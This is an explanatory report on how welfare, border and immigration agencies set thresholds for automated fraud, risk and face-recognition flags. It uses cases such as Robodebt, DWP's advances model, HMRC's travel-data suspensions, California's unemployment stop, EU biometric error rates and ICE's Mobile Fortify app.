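Welfare agencies flag people in three main ways. Some score claims for risk and check as many of the riskiest as staff have time for. Some act whenever two sets of government records disagree. In an emergency, an agency may stop a large batch of payments and restore them to people who prove they are genuine. A wrong flag usually costs someone money rather than their liberty, but the loss can begin before anyone reviews the case.

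### Scores and staff time

Where staff time decides how many high-scoring claims an agency checks, the threshold is a capacity cut-off.

Amsterdam spent years developing Smart Check, a system meant to score applications for social assistance fairly. According to the city's register of algorithms, it used 15 data points about each application and learned from historical data which applications were likely to need further investigation. An enforcement employee then checked the applications it flagged. An application can need investigation without being fraudulent, so a model trained this way can learn the habits of past investigators along with real signs of fraud.

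The Rainforest Journalism Fund summarises an investigation of the project by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Early tests showed bias, so the city revised the model and tried it on live applications. Some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system after officials concluded that it was neither fair nor effective enough.

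Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam also abandoned a fraud-scoring model, which affected migrant mothers in deprived areas most. They argue that the city could have spotted such biases before using the model by examining its categories and their history in Dutch welfare.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) still uses a scoring model to screen requests for advances, which new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can get before their first regular payment. An official record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the output as the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them without seeing the score or knowing that the model chose them. DWP mixes in some low-risk requests so that staff don't assume every case is suspect.

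DWP withholds the number of referrals and doesn't publish the threshold for making one, so outsiders can't tell whether who gets checked depends on the strength of the evidence or the size of the team. The department is investing in up to 3,000 more counter-fraud staff, which could lower the threshold if it depends on how many cases staff have time to check.

### DWP's fairness figures

The latest published fairness analysis, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group with how often those referrals were correct. A referral counts as correct if an employee declined the request. A figure of 2 means twice the comparison group's rate.

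| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
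| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 is based on very few people, since over-66s made only 0.1% of the requests. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and a smaller share of those referrals were correct, so they were more than 2.8 times as likely to be referred by mistake. Non-UK nationals were about 2.3 times as likely as UK nationals to be referred by mistake.

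DWP accepts that the age and nationality results need attention and plans to retrain the model. It counts the result for couples as good because both of their figures are below 1, but this doesn't account for how far below 1 each figure is. The model referred couples nearly as often as single people, but the referrals of couples were correct only about a quarter as often.

Suppose one in five referrals of single claimants is correct. Then about one in twenty referrals of couples, or 5%, would be correct. If the model's probabilities are accurate, every request it refers has at least the threshold chance of being fraudulent, so the threshold can't be above about 5%. If the threshold is higher than that, the model must be overestimating the risk for couples. DWP could check this by comparing predicted and actual fraud in each group.

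Probably fewer than one in five referrals from the model that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses to flag requests for advances are correct. DWP says the model is 2.9 times as good as random selection at finding fraud. It estimates that fraud and error accounted for between nothing and £60 million of the £800 million it paid in advances that year, or at most 7.5%. If fraudulent requests were about that common, roughly 22% of referrals would be correct. The share could be higher if other controls stop a lot of fraud before payment.

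Among requests that employees approved, the median delay was one day, so the harm from a mistaken referral is small. The decision rule supports a low threshold in that case, although a day's delay can matter to someone with no money for food.

DWP couldn't test for differences by race, sex or disability, because too few of the referred claimants had answered the optional equality questions. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes Amnesty International's complaint that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The Independent Monitoring Authority (2026), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, reviewed classified details and accepted that the model doesn't use nationality as a risk factor. The model could still contribute to the gap, because other details of a claim can vary with nationality.

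In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what share DWP had upheld and how the results varied between groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of those figures but said that DWP doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This may be literally true, because the advances model sends payment requests to staff for a decision. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is now testing a model to choose existing claims for review. A mistake in choosing claims could be more disruptive than a day's delay.

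### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had no risk score. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that the Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11. The Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015.

People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held annual totals. The department spread each annual total evenly over the year and compared this with what the person had reported. According to Austaxpolicy, the department then calculated "overpayments" automatically for many people, which reduced human investigation of the discrepancies.

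The table shows how this could create a false debt. In this invented example, the benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Both people claim the full $500 for the first 13 fortnights of the year and nothing afterwards. The honest one is out of work while claiming and then finds a job, while the dishonest one works all year and hides it.

| | Honest claimant | Dishonest claimant |
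|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while claiming | $0 | $1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight afterwards | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Annual total held by the tax office | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Average per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Benefit due, using the average | $650 | $650 |
| Debt under averaging | $5,850 | $5,850 |
| **Real debt** | **$0** | **$5,850** |

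The two people look identical in the tax records, so raising the threshold, for instance by ignoring small discrepancies, wouldn't separate them. The agency could tell them apart from their payslips. It can reasonably ask about the discrepancy, but not send a bill because of it.

Averaging works only for people whose earnings are steady. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission writes in The Conversation that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Many people claim benefits because their work is irregular, so the method was least reliable for the people it was most likely to flag.

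The ministers who approved the scheme may not have understood this. LSJ reports that Scott Morrison, then Social Services Minister, signed a document in February 2015 that mentioned a possible need to change the law. The proposal that later went to Cabinet didn't disclose the use of averaging or mention any legal obstacle, and the Royal Commission found it misleading.

The scheme also continued despite many warnings. Tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The anti-corruption commission NACC (2026) records that in 2018 the head of the department raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief lawyer. The government did not stop raising debts solely from averages until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal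 Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", Information Age reports. In the report's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes criticised how far officials had gone to help ministers on "a quest for savings". The savings were illusory. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, about $2,000 each, and agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

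### Travel records and child benefit

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, stopped child benefit for 23,794 families in 2025 after travel records suggested they had left the country. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, explains how a fairly successful pilot went wrong when HMRC expanded it.

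In the 2024 pilot, the Home Office compared 200,000 randomly chosen claimants with airline records and reported those who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC knew the records were unreliable, so experienced staff first looked for signs that these people still had jobs in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 people and found 61% of them ineligible. It forecast savings of £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the £3 minimum the government usually expects.

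HMRC planned to use experienced staff for the main rollout too, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. It judged the employment check too complicated for inexperienced staff to do at the start, and at a workshop in May 2025 officials decided to move it to the end of the process. No senior official was responsible for the whole scheme. The period covered by the travel data also grew from one year to five, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout began.

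A staff shortage at HMRC lowered the cut-off, because HMRC postponed the check that needed skilled staff but kept suspending payments, which didn't need them. A shortage normally raises a cut-off set by capacity, because the team can take on fewer cases.

The records included people who booked a flight but never took it, and missed the return of people who flew out and came home by train or ferry. Families in Northern Ireland could also fly out and come home through Ireland, across a land border. The BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* describes a mother who lost her payments after a five-day trip to New York. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that another family never left because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

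By April 2026 HMRC had found 59% of the families eligible and 38% ineligible, with the rest unresolved. When it brought back a simpler employment check, it automatically restored 5,327 payments. If it had run that check first, about 49% of its suspensions would have been correct instead of 38%. This is still well below the pilot's 61%, so the missing check doesn't explain the whole decline. The longer period may have contributed. HMRC points to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone, which may have let some ineligible people pass as eligible.

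HMRC realised around mid-October that it needed to act, but the National Audit Office's weekly figures show that HMRC opened its largest batch of cases, 5,240, in the week beginning 20 October. It stopped opening new cases at the end of the month.

The scheme resumed in March 2026 with the employment check back at the start. Families now get a month to prove their eligibility before payments stop. HMRC initially limited itself to 50 new cases a week so that it could watch for problems, and later raised the limit to about 100. This is also a capacity cut-off, but HMRC chose it to limit the harm from mistakes.

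### California's emergency stop

Criminals made huge numbers of false unemployment claims in the United States during the Covid pandemic, often with stolen identities. In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) hired a fraud consultant to review nearly 10 million claims. The consultant flagged 1.1 million of them, according to *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), a report by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature. EDD stopped paying those claims without warning, and workers had to verify their identity through a new service or lose their claims.

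More than half of the flagged claims, about 600,000, turned out to be legitimate, and those workers went several weeks without benefits. At the regular programme's average of about $330 a week, the stop withheld roughly $200 million a week from people entitled to it.

The other 500,000 claims were not necessarily fraudulent. In February 2021, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*, about 454,000 people had never opened the email telling them to verify their identity, and another 71,000 had given up or failed. EDD classed only 67,000 claims as known or suspected fraud, about 6% of those flagged. Many of the people who ignored the email were probably fraudsters, but some may have found work or missed the message. The share of flagged claims that were fraudulent could therefore have been anywhere from about 6% to 45%.

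The argument for stopping payments first is that the state can repay an honest worker later but may never recover money from a criminal. If 45% of the flags were correct and any money paid to fraudsters would be lost, stopping first was justified as long as delaying a dollar to an honest worker for a few weeks did less than about 83 cents' worth of harm. If only 6% were correct, the limit falls to about 6 cents. Missing several weeks of income can mean missing the rent, so stopping payments first is hard to defend if 6% of the flags were correct and debatable if 45% were.

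The Legislative Analyst's Office suggests that EDD could have given workers 30 days' notice. At $330 a week, this would have paid fraudsters about $95 million more if only the 67,000 claims were false, and about $700 million more if all 500,000 were. EDD could have reduced that cost by setting two thresholds, so that it stopped the most suspicious claims immediately and gave everyone else notice.

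The Legislative Analyst's Office says financial pressure led EDD to put preventing fraud ahead of paying eligible workers. Employers fund the benefits through a tax that rises when their former workers claim them, the federal government presses states to avoid overpayments, and the state's fund was chronically short of money.

### Who has to prove the mistake?

In all three of these schemes, the person flagged had to clear their own name.

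| Scheme | What happened before a full check | What the person had to show | If they couldn't or didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Government claimed a debt | What they earned each fortnight, sometimes years earlier | Debt based on the average could stand |
| Child benefit, 2025 | HMRC stopped payments | That they lived in the UK | HMRC ended the benefit |
| California, 2020–21 | EDD stopped payments | Their identity | EDD closed the claim |

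Responding to a flag can take a lot of work, although HMRC had predicted only a "small additional administrational burden". It gave families a month to reply and asked for return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary from their doctor. People who had travelled to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

During the pandemic, EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims because workers hadn't supplied information it asked for. At the time, each of its field offices had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened post, and fewer than 1% of callers to its call centres reached anyone. About 200,000 workers appealed, and the appeals board overturned 78% of those decisions. About 94% of the disqualifications were never appealed, and the error rate among them may have been lower, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

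Putting the burden on claimants also makes a scheme look more accurate than it is. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people, of whom 300 are ineligible. If none of those 300 replies, and 140 of the 700 eligible people also fail to reply, the agency will end 440 claims and may report that 44% of its flags were correct, although the true figure is 30%. HMRC's process ended payments to people who didn't respond, so its 38% may include some eligible families. EDD counted state claims as fraudulent when workers failed to confirm their identity, which is partly why the Legislative Analyst's Office thinks EDD's fraud estimate is too high.

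Agencies sometimes hold the evidence themselves. HMRC's own payroll records cleared thousands of families, and EDD asked workers for job histories that employers had already reported to it. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) criticises DWP for blaming claimants who misreport income from other benefits when DWP's own records already show what they receive. Agencies can reasonably ask claimants for facts that only claimants know, but an agency that searches its own files first for everything else will make fewer mistakes at any threshold.

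### How much money do the flags save?

Agencies reply that fraud harms the public too. DWP overpaid an estimated £9.7 billion in 2025–26, excluding the state pension, including £6.8 billion in fraud. LAist (2021) reported that EDD had confirmed at least $11.4 billion in fraudulent payments by January 2021. DWP and HMRC also argue that checking the riskiest cases spares other claimants from checks. That is a good argument for targeting, since HMRC's alternative was to make nearly seven million families reconfirm their eligibility, but it doesn't justify stopping payments before the check.

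The savings have often been smaller than the size of the problem suggests. DWP credits its advances model with helping to more than halve fraud on advances. But DWP's most senior official said in a letter to Parliament that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). He credited the wider set of controls with preventing much more. The department doesn't measure fraud on advances with random checks, so nobody can say how much of the decline is due to the model.

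HMRC had assumed its first rollout would save £128 million in the year, but it estimates the saving at £60 million, partly because it completed fewer cases than planned. That is about £6,600 for each ineligible family, or nearly three years of benefit for two children, so the total must include payments from other years. The savings counted for future years depend on how long HMRC thinks it would have kept paying. HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people by April 2026, so the official accounts include almost nothing for the harm to the roughly 14,000 families it wrongly cut off.

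In California, $18.7 billion of the suspected fraud, about 94%, was in temporary federal programmes that lacked the basic safeguards of the state's regular scheme. Checking identities before paying would have prevented some of that loss without interrupting anyone's existing benefits. EDD put fraud in the regular scheme at $1.3 billion over the whole pandemic, but the Legislative Analyst's Office thinks the true figure could be as low as $100 million. The same office estimates that wrongful denials cost eligible workers between $500 million and $1 billion every year.

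## How do border and immigration agencies set their thresholds?

Travellers must score above the threshold to get through a passport gate, so setting it too high harms innocent people. In risk screening and street face searches, people who score above the threshold are flagged, so the harm to innocent people comes from setting it too low. The European Union sets the error rates for its identity checks in published law. Immigration agencies usually choose the other thresholds themselves, often without disclosing them.

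### Why a gate can be too strict

A border gate compares a traveller's face with the photo in a passport or a government file. The border agency worries about false matches, which let an impostor in on somebody else's documents, while an honest traveller worries about false negatives, where the gate fails to match them to their own photo.

Nearly everyone who uses an automated border gate is honest. Suppose 10,000 genuine travellers and 2 impostors use the gates in a day, and the software rejects 1% of the genuine travellers and both impostors. Of the 102 people rejected, 100 have done nothing wrong. That is tolerable if an officer is waiting to check their passports by eye, but much less so if they miss a flight or the officer assumes the software is right.

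In 2018 the United States began a pilot that replaced boarding passes with a camera at the aircraft door. The software compares each passenger's face with photos of the people booked on the flight. A match lets the passenger board and, for visa holders and some others, records their departure from the country.

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) tested face recognition on 567 simulated flights of 420 passengers each, using real photos from US airports. They set each algorithm's threshold so that 1 in 3,333 searches for someone who wasn't on the flight would return a match, then counted the passengers the software failed to recognise.

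| Algorithm | Missed, one earlier photo per passenger | Missed, all earlier photos | Missed, one photo, list of 42,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs, February 2021 | 0.13% | 0.02% | 0.61% |
| Idemia, March 2021 | 0.15% | 0.02% | 0.49% |
| NEC, October 2018 | 1.29% | 0.99% | 1.78% |
| NEC, June 2018 | 18.85% | 15.41% | 91.97% |

If the system had only one earlier photo of each passenger, the best algorithm would fail to recognize about one passenger every two flights. The October 2018 version from NEC, which supplied the US system, would fail to recognize about five per flight. All four algorithms had the same false positive rate, so the choice of software mattered far more to honest passengers than a small change in the threshold.

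These figures are now out of date. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* that the leading algorithms now score similarly on the standard one-to-one tests, and that developers compete on demographic differences and difficult images instead.

Grother and colleagues say that a rate of 1 in 3,333 means one mismatch in about eight flights. They are right that whether this is too many is essentially a policy question, but the flight figure makes the risk sound much larger than it is. The rate applies only to people who aren't on the passenger list, so there would be one mismatch in eight flights only if everyone trying to board were an impostor. If one person in 1,000 at the door were an impostor, one would get through every 8,000 flights or so.

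Congress had already set a target for missed matches in a 2007 law, which specified that the government should verify 97% of travellers' exits. Nearly all the algorithms could do this in the simulation. But an agency with bad software could meet the target by lowering the threshold and accepting more false matches, so a law has to specify both error rates together.

### Error rates in European law

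The EU's Entry/Exit System records when short-stay visitors from outside the EU cross its external borders, and identifies those who have stayed too long. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets the error rates for both false matches and missed matches.

| Task | False match or false positive rate | Missed matches must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Check one traveller's face | 0.05% | 1% |
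| Check one traveller's fingerprints | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Search all records by fingerprint | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Search all records by face and fingerprint | 0.1% | 1% |

There is no row for searching all the records by face alone.

In 2017, the European Parliament and the member states' governments passed the regulation that created the system and left these values to the Commission. The Commission adopted them after receiving opinions from the Smart Borders Committee, which represents the member states, and the EU's data protection supervisor. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the system, has to measure the error rates at least once a month.

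The decision specifies error rates and never mentions a similarity score. If eu-LISA replaces the matching software, the scores may change completely, but the new software has to reach the same accuracy. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the Home Office's Immigration Enforcement sets its own accuracy thresholds for live cameras. Its minimum of 0.64, by contrast with the European requirement, is meaningful only on NEC's scale. The European decision limits how many matches the software may miss at a false match rate of 0.05%, but it does not explicitly require every gate to run at that setting.

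eu-LISA's method of measurement is a good one, and resembles the test that British police could run on old cases. The system takes real travellers at real borders and searches for them both with and without their own records.

The legal definition of the false positive identification rate is muddled, however. It describes the share of returned *matches* that belong to somebody else, while the measurement procedure tests *searches* for people whose records are missing. Suppose border guards search for 100,000 people who say they have never registered, and 100 of them have in fact registered under another name. At the permitted rates, the system would find 99 of the 100 and wrongly match about 100 of the others. The false positive rate would be 0.1% as eu-LISA measures it, but about half of the matches would be wrong. An officer who had read only the legal definition might think 999 matches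 in 1,000 were right.

When 100 million people are on file, a false positive rate of 0.1% per search allows only one false match in about 100 billion comparisons. This helps explain why the system combines faces with fingerprints.

The monitoring also has weaknesses. eu-LISA checks the performance of a system it runs itself, and the decision's monitoring rules require overall rates but not separate figures by sex, age or nationality. The stakes rose on 19 May 2025, when the EU started a shared matching service that can search several databases at once, including the Schengen Information System, which holds police and border alerts. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/875* (2025), separate decisions from 2021 set the performance requirements for that service.

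### Passenger data and travel permits

Risk flags don't involve a claimed identity. Under an EU directive, airlines send national authorities the booking details of everyone who flies into or out of the EU, such as itinerary, payment method and baggage. Software compares these details with police databases and with preset criteria meant to pick out terrorists and serious criminals.

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on whether automated screening of air passenger data is lawful. Citing a Commission document, it found that at least five out of six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be false matches when staff checked them. Precision was therefore at most about 17%, and probably lower, because a flag that survives the check means only that an official thought the person deserved more attention, not that the person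 is a terrorist.

The Court upheld the system anyway, subject to limits. It said that so many errors could limit the system's usefulness but didn't make it unsuitable, because the system had identified some dangerous passengers. It also said that the system's suitability depended on staff checking the results properly. Under the decision rule, acting on a flag with a one-in-six chance of being right makes sense if acting on a wrong flag is no more than a fifth as bad as missing a suspect. That chance seems high enough to justify having an official read a booking record, but it would be far too low to justify an arrest at the airport.

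The judgment therefore focuses mainly on what happens after the system flags someone. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a legal commentary on the case, member states must give reviewers clear and objective criteria for checking a match, and people affected must be able to learn enough to decide whether to go to court. The judges did not set a maximum error rate, unlike the Commission, which had done so for fingerprints and faces. The five-in-six figure is hard to act on because it combines database matches with matches to the preset criteria. Better identity data would fix errors involving people who share a name with a suspect, but errors caused by the criteria would require narrower criteria.

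ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa, also uses preset criteria. Under the 2018 regulation that created it, several bodies share the job of setting them:

- The Commission specifies the risks, such as overstaying, partly from statistics on past travellers.
- A central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, turns these into risk indicators, which combine details such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation.
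- A screening board of national officials, Frontex and Europol has to be consulted, and a separate board advises on fundamental rights.

If an applicant fits an indicator, a national office reviews the application individually and may not refuse it automatically because of the match.

The breadth of an indicator works like a threshold here, although no similarity score is involved. An indicator that covers men aged 20 to 25 from one city flags fewer people than one that covers men aged 20 to 40 from the whole country. Suppose 1% of all applicants overstay, and the central unit finds a group in which 3% do. Flagging the group triples the hit rate, but 97 of every 100 people flagged would have left on time. The published procedure specifies who may choose an indicator's breadth, which is better than having no one acknowledge the choice, but it doesn't specify how many honest applicants an indicator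 may flag.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a risk score called the "Hurricane Score" to rate, from one to five, how likely people living in the community during their immigration cases were to abscond. ICE introduced the score in 2019 and has since retired it, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

### Mobile Fortify

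ICE agents also carry a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that identifies people from their faces. It was introduced on 20 May 2025, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). An agent photographs someone, and the app sends the picture to the Traveler Verification Service, the same system that checks passengers at aircraft doors. If there is no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search with those. According to an internal document summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, people can't decline, and the government keeps the pictures for 15 years, even when they match nobody.

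No public document seems to give the app's match threshold or its false positive rate. But the app can't safely use the threshold from the boarding test, which produced one false positive in 3,333 searches of a list of 420 people, or about one false match in 1.4 million comparisons. According to 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* and its earlier reporting on a user manual, ICE calls the app's results "definitive", and the app can draw on 200 million images. The table shows how the boarding threshold would perform on databases of different sizes if the software compared the picture with every image.

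| Search | Images searched | False matches per search |
|---|---|---|
| Boarding a flight | 420 | 0.0003 |
| Street search, 404 Media's figure | 200 million | about 140 |
| Street search, Bloomberg's figure | 1.2 billion | about 860 |

The last row uses the size of the government databases behind the app, as reported in Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). One search may not cover all of them. But to return the wrong person in only one of every 1,000 searches of 200 million images, the software would have to make no more than one false match per 200 billion comparisons. Photographs of people detained in the street are also harder to match, because they aren't posing for a fixed camera. Some may not be in the database at all.

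Two episodes in Oregon give some idea of how the app, Mobile Fortify, works. In about October 2025, agents scanned a detained woman and got two different names, both wrong, according to a border official's testimony that 404 Media obtained. A low threshold would be expected to produce this result if she wasn't in the database, because a slightly different picture can bring up a different lookalike. But Truthout describes footage of a raid on farm workers in which an agent says that the app "couldn't find him". If this means that the search returned no matches, the app must have some minimum score, or at least some check on image quality, though two cases can't show how high any minimum score is.

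How much weight agents give a match is a bigger worry than the threshold. ICE told members of Congress that agents should trust the app over a birth certificate. Suppose agents scan 1,000 people who show a US birth certificate, of whom 990 are citizens and 10 are deportable people with false papers. If the app correctly identifies 9 of the 10 but wrongly matches 1% of the citizens to somebody deportable, it will produce 9 correct matches and about 10 wrong ones. Even if it wrongly matched only 0.1% of the citizens, about one match in ten would wrongly flag a citizen. ICE can't know that a match is more reliable than a birth certificate unless it knows the app's error rate on street photos. If it does know the rate, it should publish the figure.

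The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, says in its *AI Use Case Inventory* that officers often work with limited information and that the app helps them confirm people's identities more quickly. A correct match could also clear a person who might otherwise spend hours in custody while agents check. But that benefit depends on agents accepting other evidence when the app is wrong, and ICE instructs them not to.

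Agents had used the app more than 100,000 times by early 2026, according to a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago reported by Biometric Update. If half of those searches were for people not in the database, a false positive rate of 1% would match about 500 people to a stranger. Few such mismatches are publicly known, but people who have been scanned are rarely willing to speak publicly, according to a Mother Jones (2026) article about one who did.

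Privacy officials could have examined these risks before agents started using the app. According to a joint letter from the privacy group EPIC and other organisations (EPIC, 2025), an internal analysis found that the app required a privacy impact assessment, but officials decided that existing paperwork was enough. DHS lists the app as "high-impact", a category that requires testing before use, monitoring for harm and a way to appeal.

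Most of the legal challenges concern what agents may do and raise accuracy only indirectly. Illinois and Chicago object that agents can scan people without any individual reason to suspect them. In February 2026 the government said it would ask the court to dismiss the case (Mustafa, 2026, *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*). That month a judge in Oregon ordered agents there to stop making immigration arrests without a warrant unless they had first made the individual findings the law requires. The government appealed in April (Yoder, 2026, *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*). The Oregon order could limit the damage from a bad match at any threshold, because it requires a reason specific to the person arrested.

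The Kentucky ruling of November 2026 that police can't arrest somebody on an uncorroborated AI match points in the same direction. However, it concerned a criminal charge, and immigration arrests have their own rules. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) describes a bill that would ban federal biometric systems that Congress has not explicitly authorised. If the bill passed, lawmakers could make error rates a condition of authorising the app, much as the EU did for its borders.

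### Eighteen, plus a margin

Britain plans to use facial age estimation, software that guesses a person's age from a photograph, on asylum seekers who say they are children. Ministers announced in July 2025 that they would test it and hoped to bring it into use during 2026. A wrong answer can put a child in accommodation or detention with adults, or an adult in a home or classroom with children.

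The software's age estimates are uncertain, so the Home Office can't treat everyone with an estimate of 18 or over as an adult. It needs a margin above 18, and that margin is the threshold. The table assumes that estimates are right on average and spread around the true age in a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. These figures are invented, and real software may do better or worse.

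| Treat as an adult if the estimate is at least | 17-year-olds treated as adults | 20-year-olds treated as children | 25-year-olds treated as children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 25% | 1% |
| 21 | 9% | 63% | 9% |
| 23 | 2% | 84% | 25% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 95% | 50% |

Raising the threshold from 21 to 25 would protect almost all of the 17-year-olds, but half of the 25-year-olds would then pass as children. Better software would reduce both errors, though a difference of a year or two will probably always be hard to see in a face.

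The Home Office has already faced a dispute over the threshold officers use when they judge a claimant's age themselves. Its guidance told officers to treat a claimant as an adult only if their appearance and demeanour very strongly suggested that they were "significantly over 18". After the Court of Appeal ruled against that policy in 2019, the department changed the wording to 25 or over. It went back to the old wording after winning in the Supreme Court in 2021. That wording doesn't specify how far over 18 a claimant must appear to be. Software would force officials to set a number, which is an advantage because people could then argue about it.

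To choose a threshold, the Home Office would need results for young people like the ones it assesses, with ages established from reliable documents, which many asylum seekers don't have. An average error measured in a laboratory wouldn't be enough. Critics fear that hardship and a long journey make some teenagers look older than they are. If the software overestimated the ages of such a group by two years on average, a threshold of 21 would classify 25% of the group's 17-year-olds as adults, instead of 9%.

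An agency could use two cut-offs instead of one. Officials could accept a person's claim to be a child if the age estimate was below 18, treat people with estimates far above 18 as adults unless other evidence contradicted this, and send everyone in between to social workers for a full assessment. That would cost more, and the size of the middle band would depend partly on how many social workers were available.

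## Does human review make up for a low threshold?

Agencies that use a low threshold usually say that the software only suggests matches and a trained person decides. The Home Office says that in British mugshot searches, an operator and then an investigating officer check each match. When it published the evidence of bias in these searches, the Home Office said in its summary that police were confident that "established training, processes and operational practices protect the public" from that bias.

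Human review can make up for a low threshold only if reviewers are good at telling strangers apart, judge each match for themselves instead of deferring to the system's result, have enough time, and feel free to reject every candidate.

### How accurate are reviewers?

Comparing strangers' faces is harder than recognising a friend in a bad photograph. David White and colleagues tested Australian passport officers for *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014). When the officers compared photo IDs with the people presenting them, they accepted 14% of the photos that showed somebody else and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. They did no better than students at comparing photographs, and no better than the general public on a standard test. Some officers were very accurate, but length of service didn't predict which ones.

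*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White and colleagues, 2015) tested a task closer to police work. Participants reviewed candidate lists that software had picked from a large database of passport photos, and they made the wrong decision more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate than either group.

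Specialists can be very accurate at comparing faces when they have plenty of time. In 2018 Jonathon Phillips and colleagues gave 184 people 20 difficult pairs of photographs, and allowed the face specialists three months. They measured accuracy as the chance that a person would rate a random pair of photographs of the same person as more alike than a random pair of two different people. Guessing would score 0.5. The typical student scored 0.68 and the typical facial examiner 0.93.

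Regulators tend to recommend training. In August 2026 the UK's data protection regulator asked for better training and clearer senior oversight of police staff who use facial recognition, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. Futurescot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland* covers a Scottish review that recommended an analysis of staff training needs. Training can teach officers what a match means and which images to reject, but it is less likely to make them much better at comparing faces. Alice Towler and colleagues evaluated professional courses in 2019 and found small improvements at best. Testing people before giving them the job looks more promising, because they differ so much in their ability to compare faces.

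### Why better software makes the job harder

Reviewers don't see random strangers. They see the strangers whom the software found most similar out of everyone in the database.

Suppose one person in 100,000 looks enough like a suspect to fool a careful reviewer. A database of 1,000 people would contain such a lookalike about 1% of the time, but a database of 19 million would contain about 190. Good software would put these lookalikes at the top of its results, while poor software might miss them and list people who merely share the suspect's age and hairstyle, whom a reviewer could easily reject.

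With a sensible threshold, better software still protects innocent people, because it can tell most lookalikes from the suspect and return nobody when the suspect isn't in the database. Without a threshold, better software is more likely to list the right person when the suspect is in the database, but it can increase the number of innocent people whom reviewers forward when the suspect isn't.

Reviewers' error rates on randomly paired faces therefore understate the errors they would make in this job. An agency needs to measure their errors on lists from its own software and database.

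### What happens when reviewers see the machine's answer

John Howard and colleagues (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw a label saying that a computer or a human had already judged the pair to be the same person or different people. The labels shifted ratings by about a full step on the response scale. Labels attributed to a computer had the same effect as those attributed to a human, although the volunteers said they trusted humans less.

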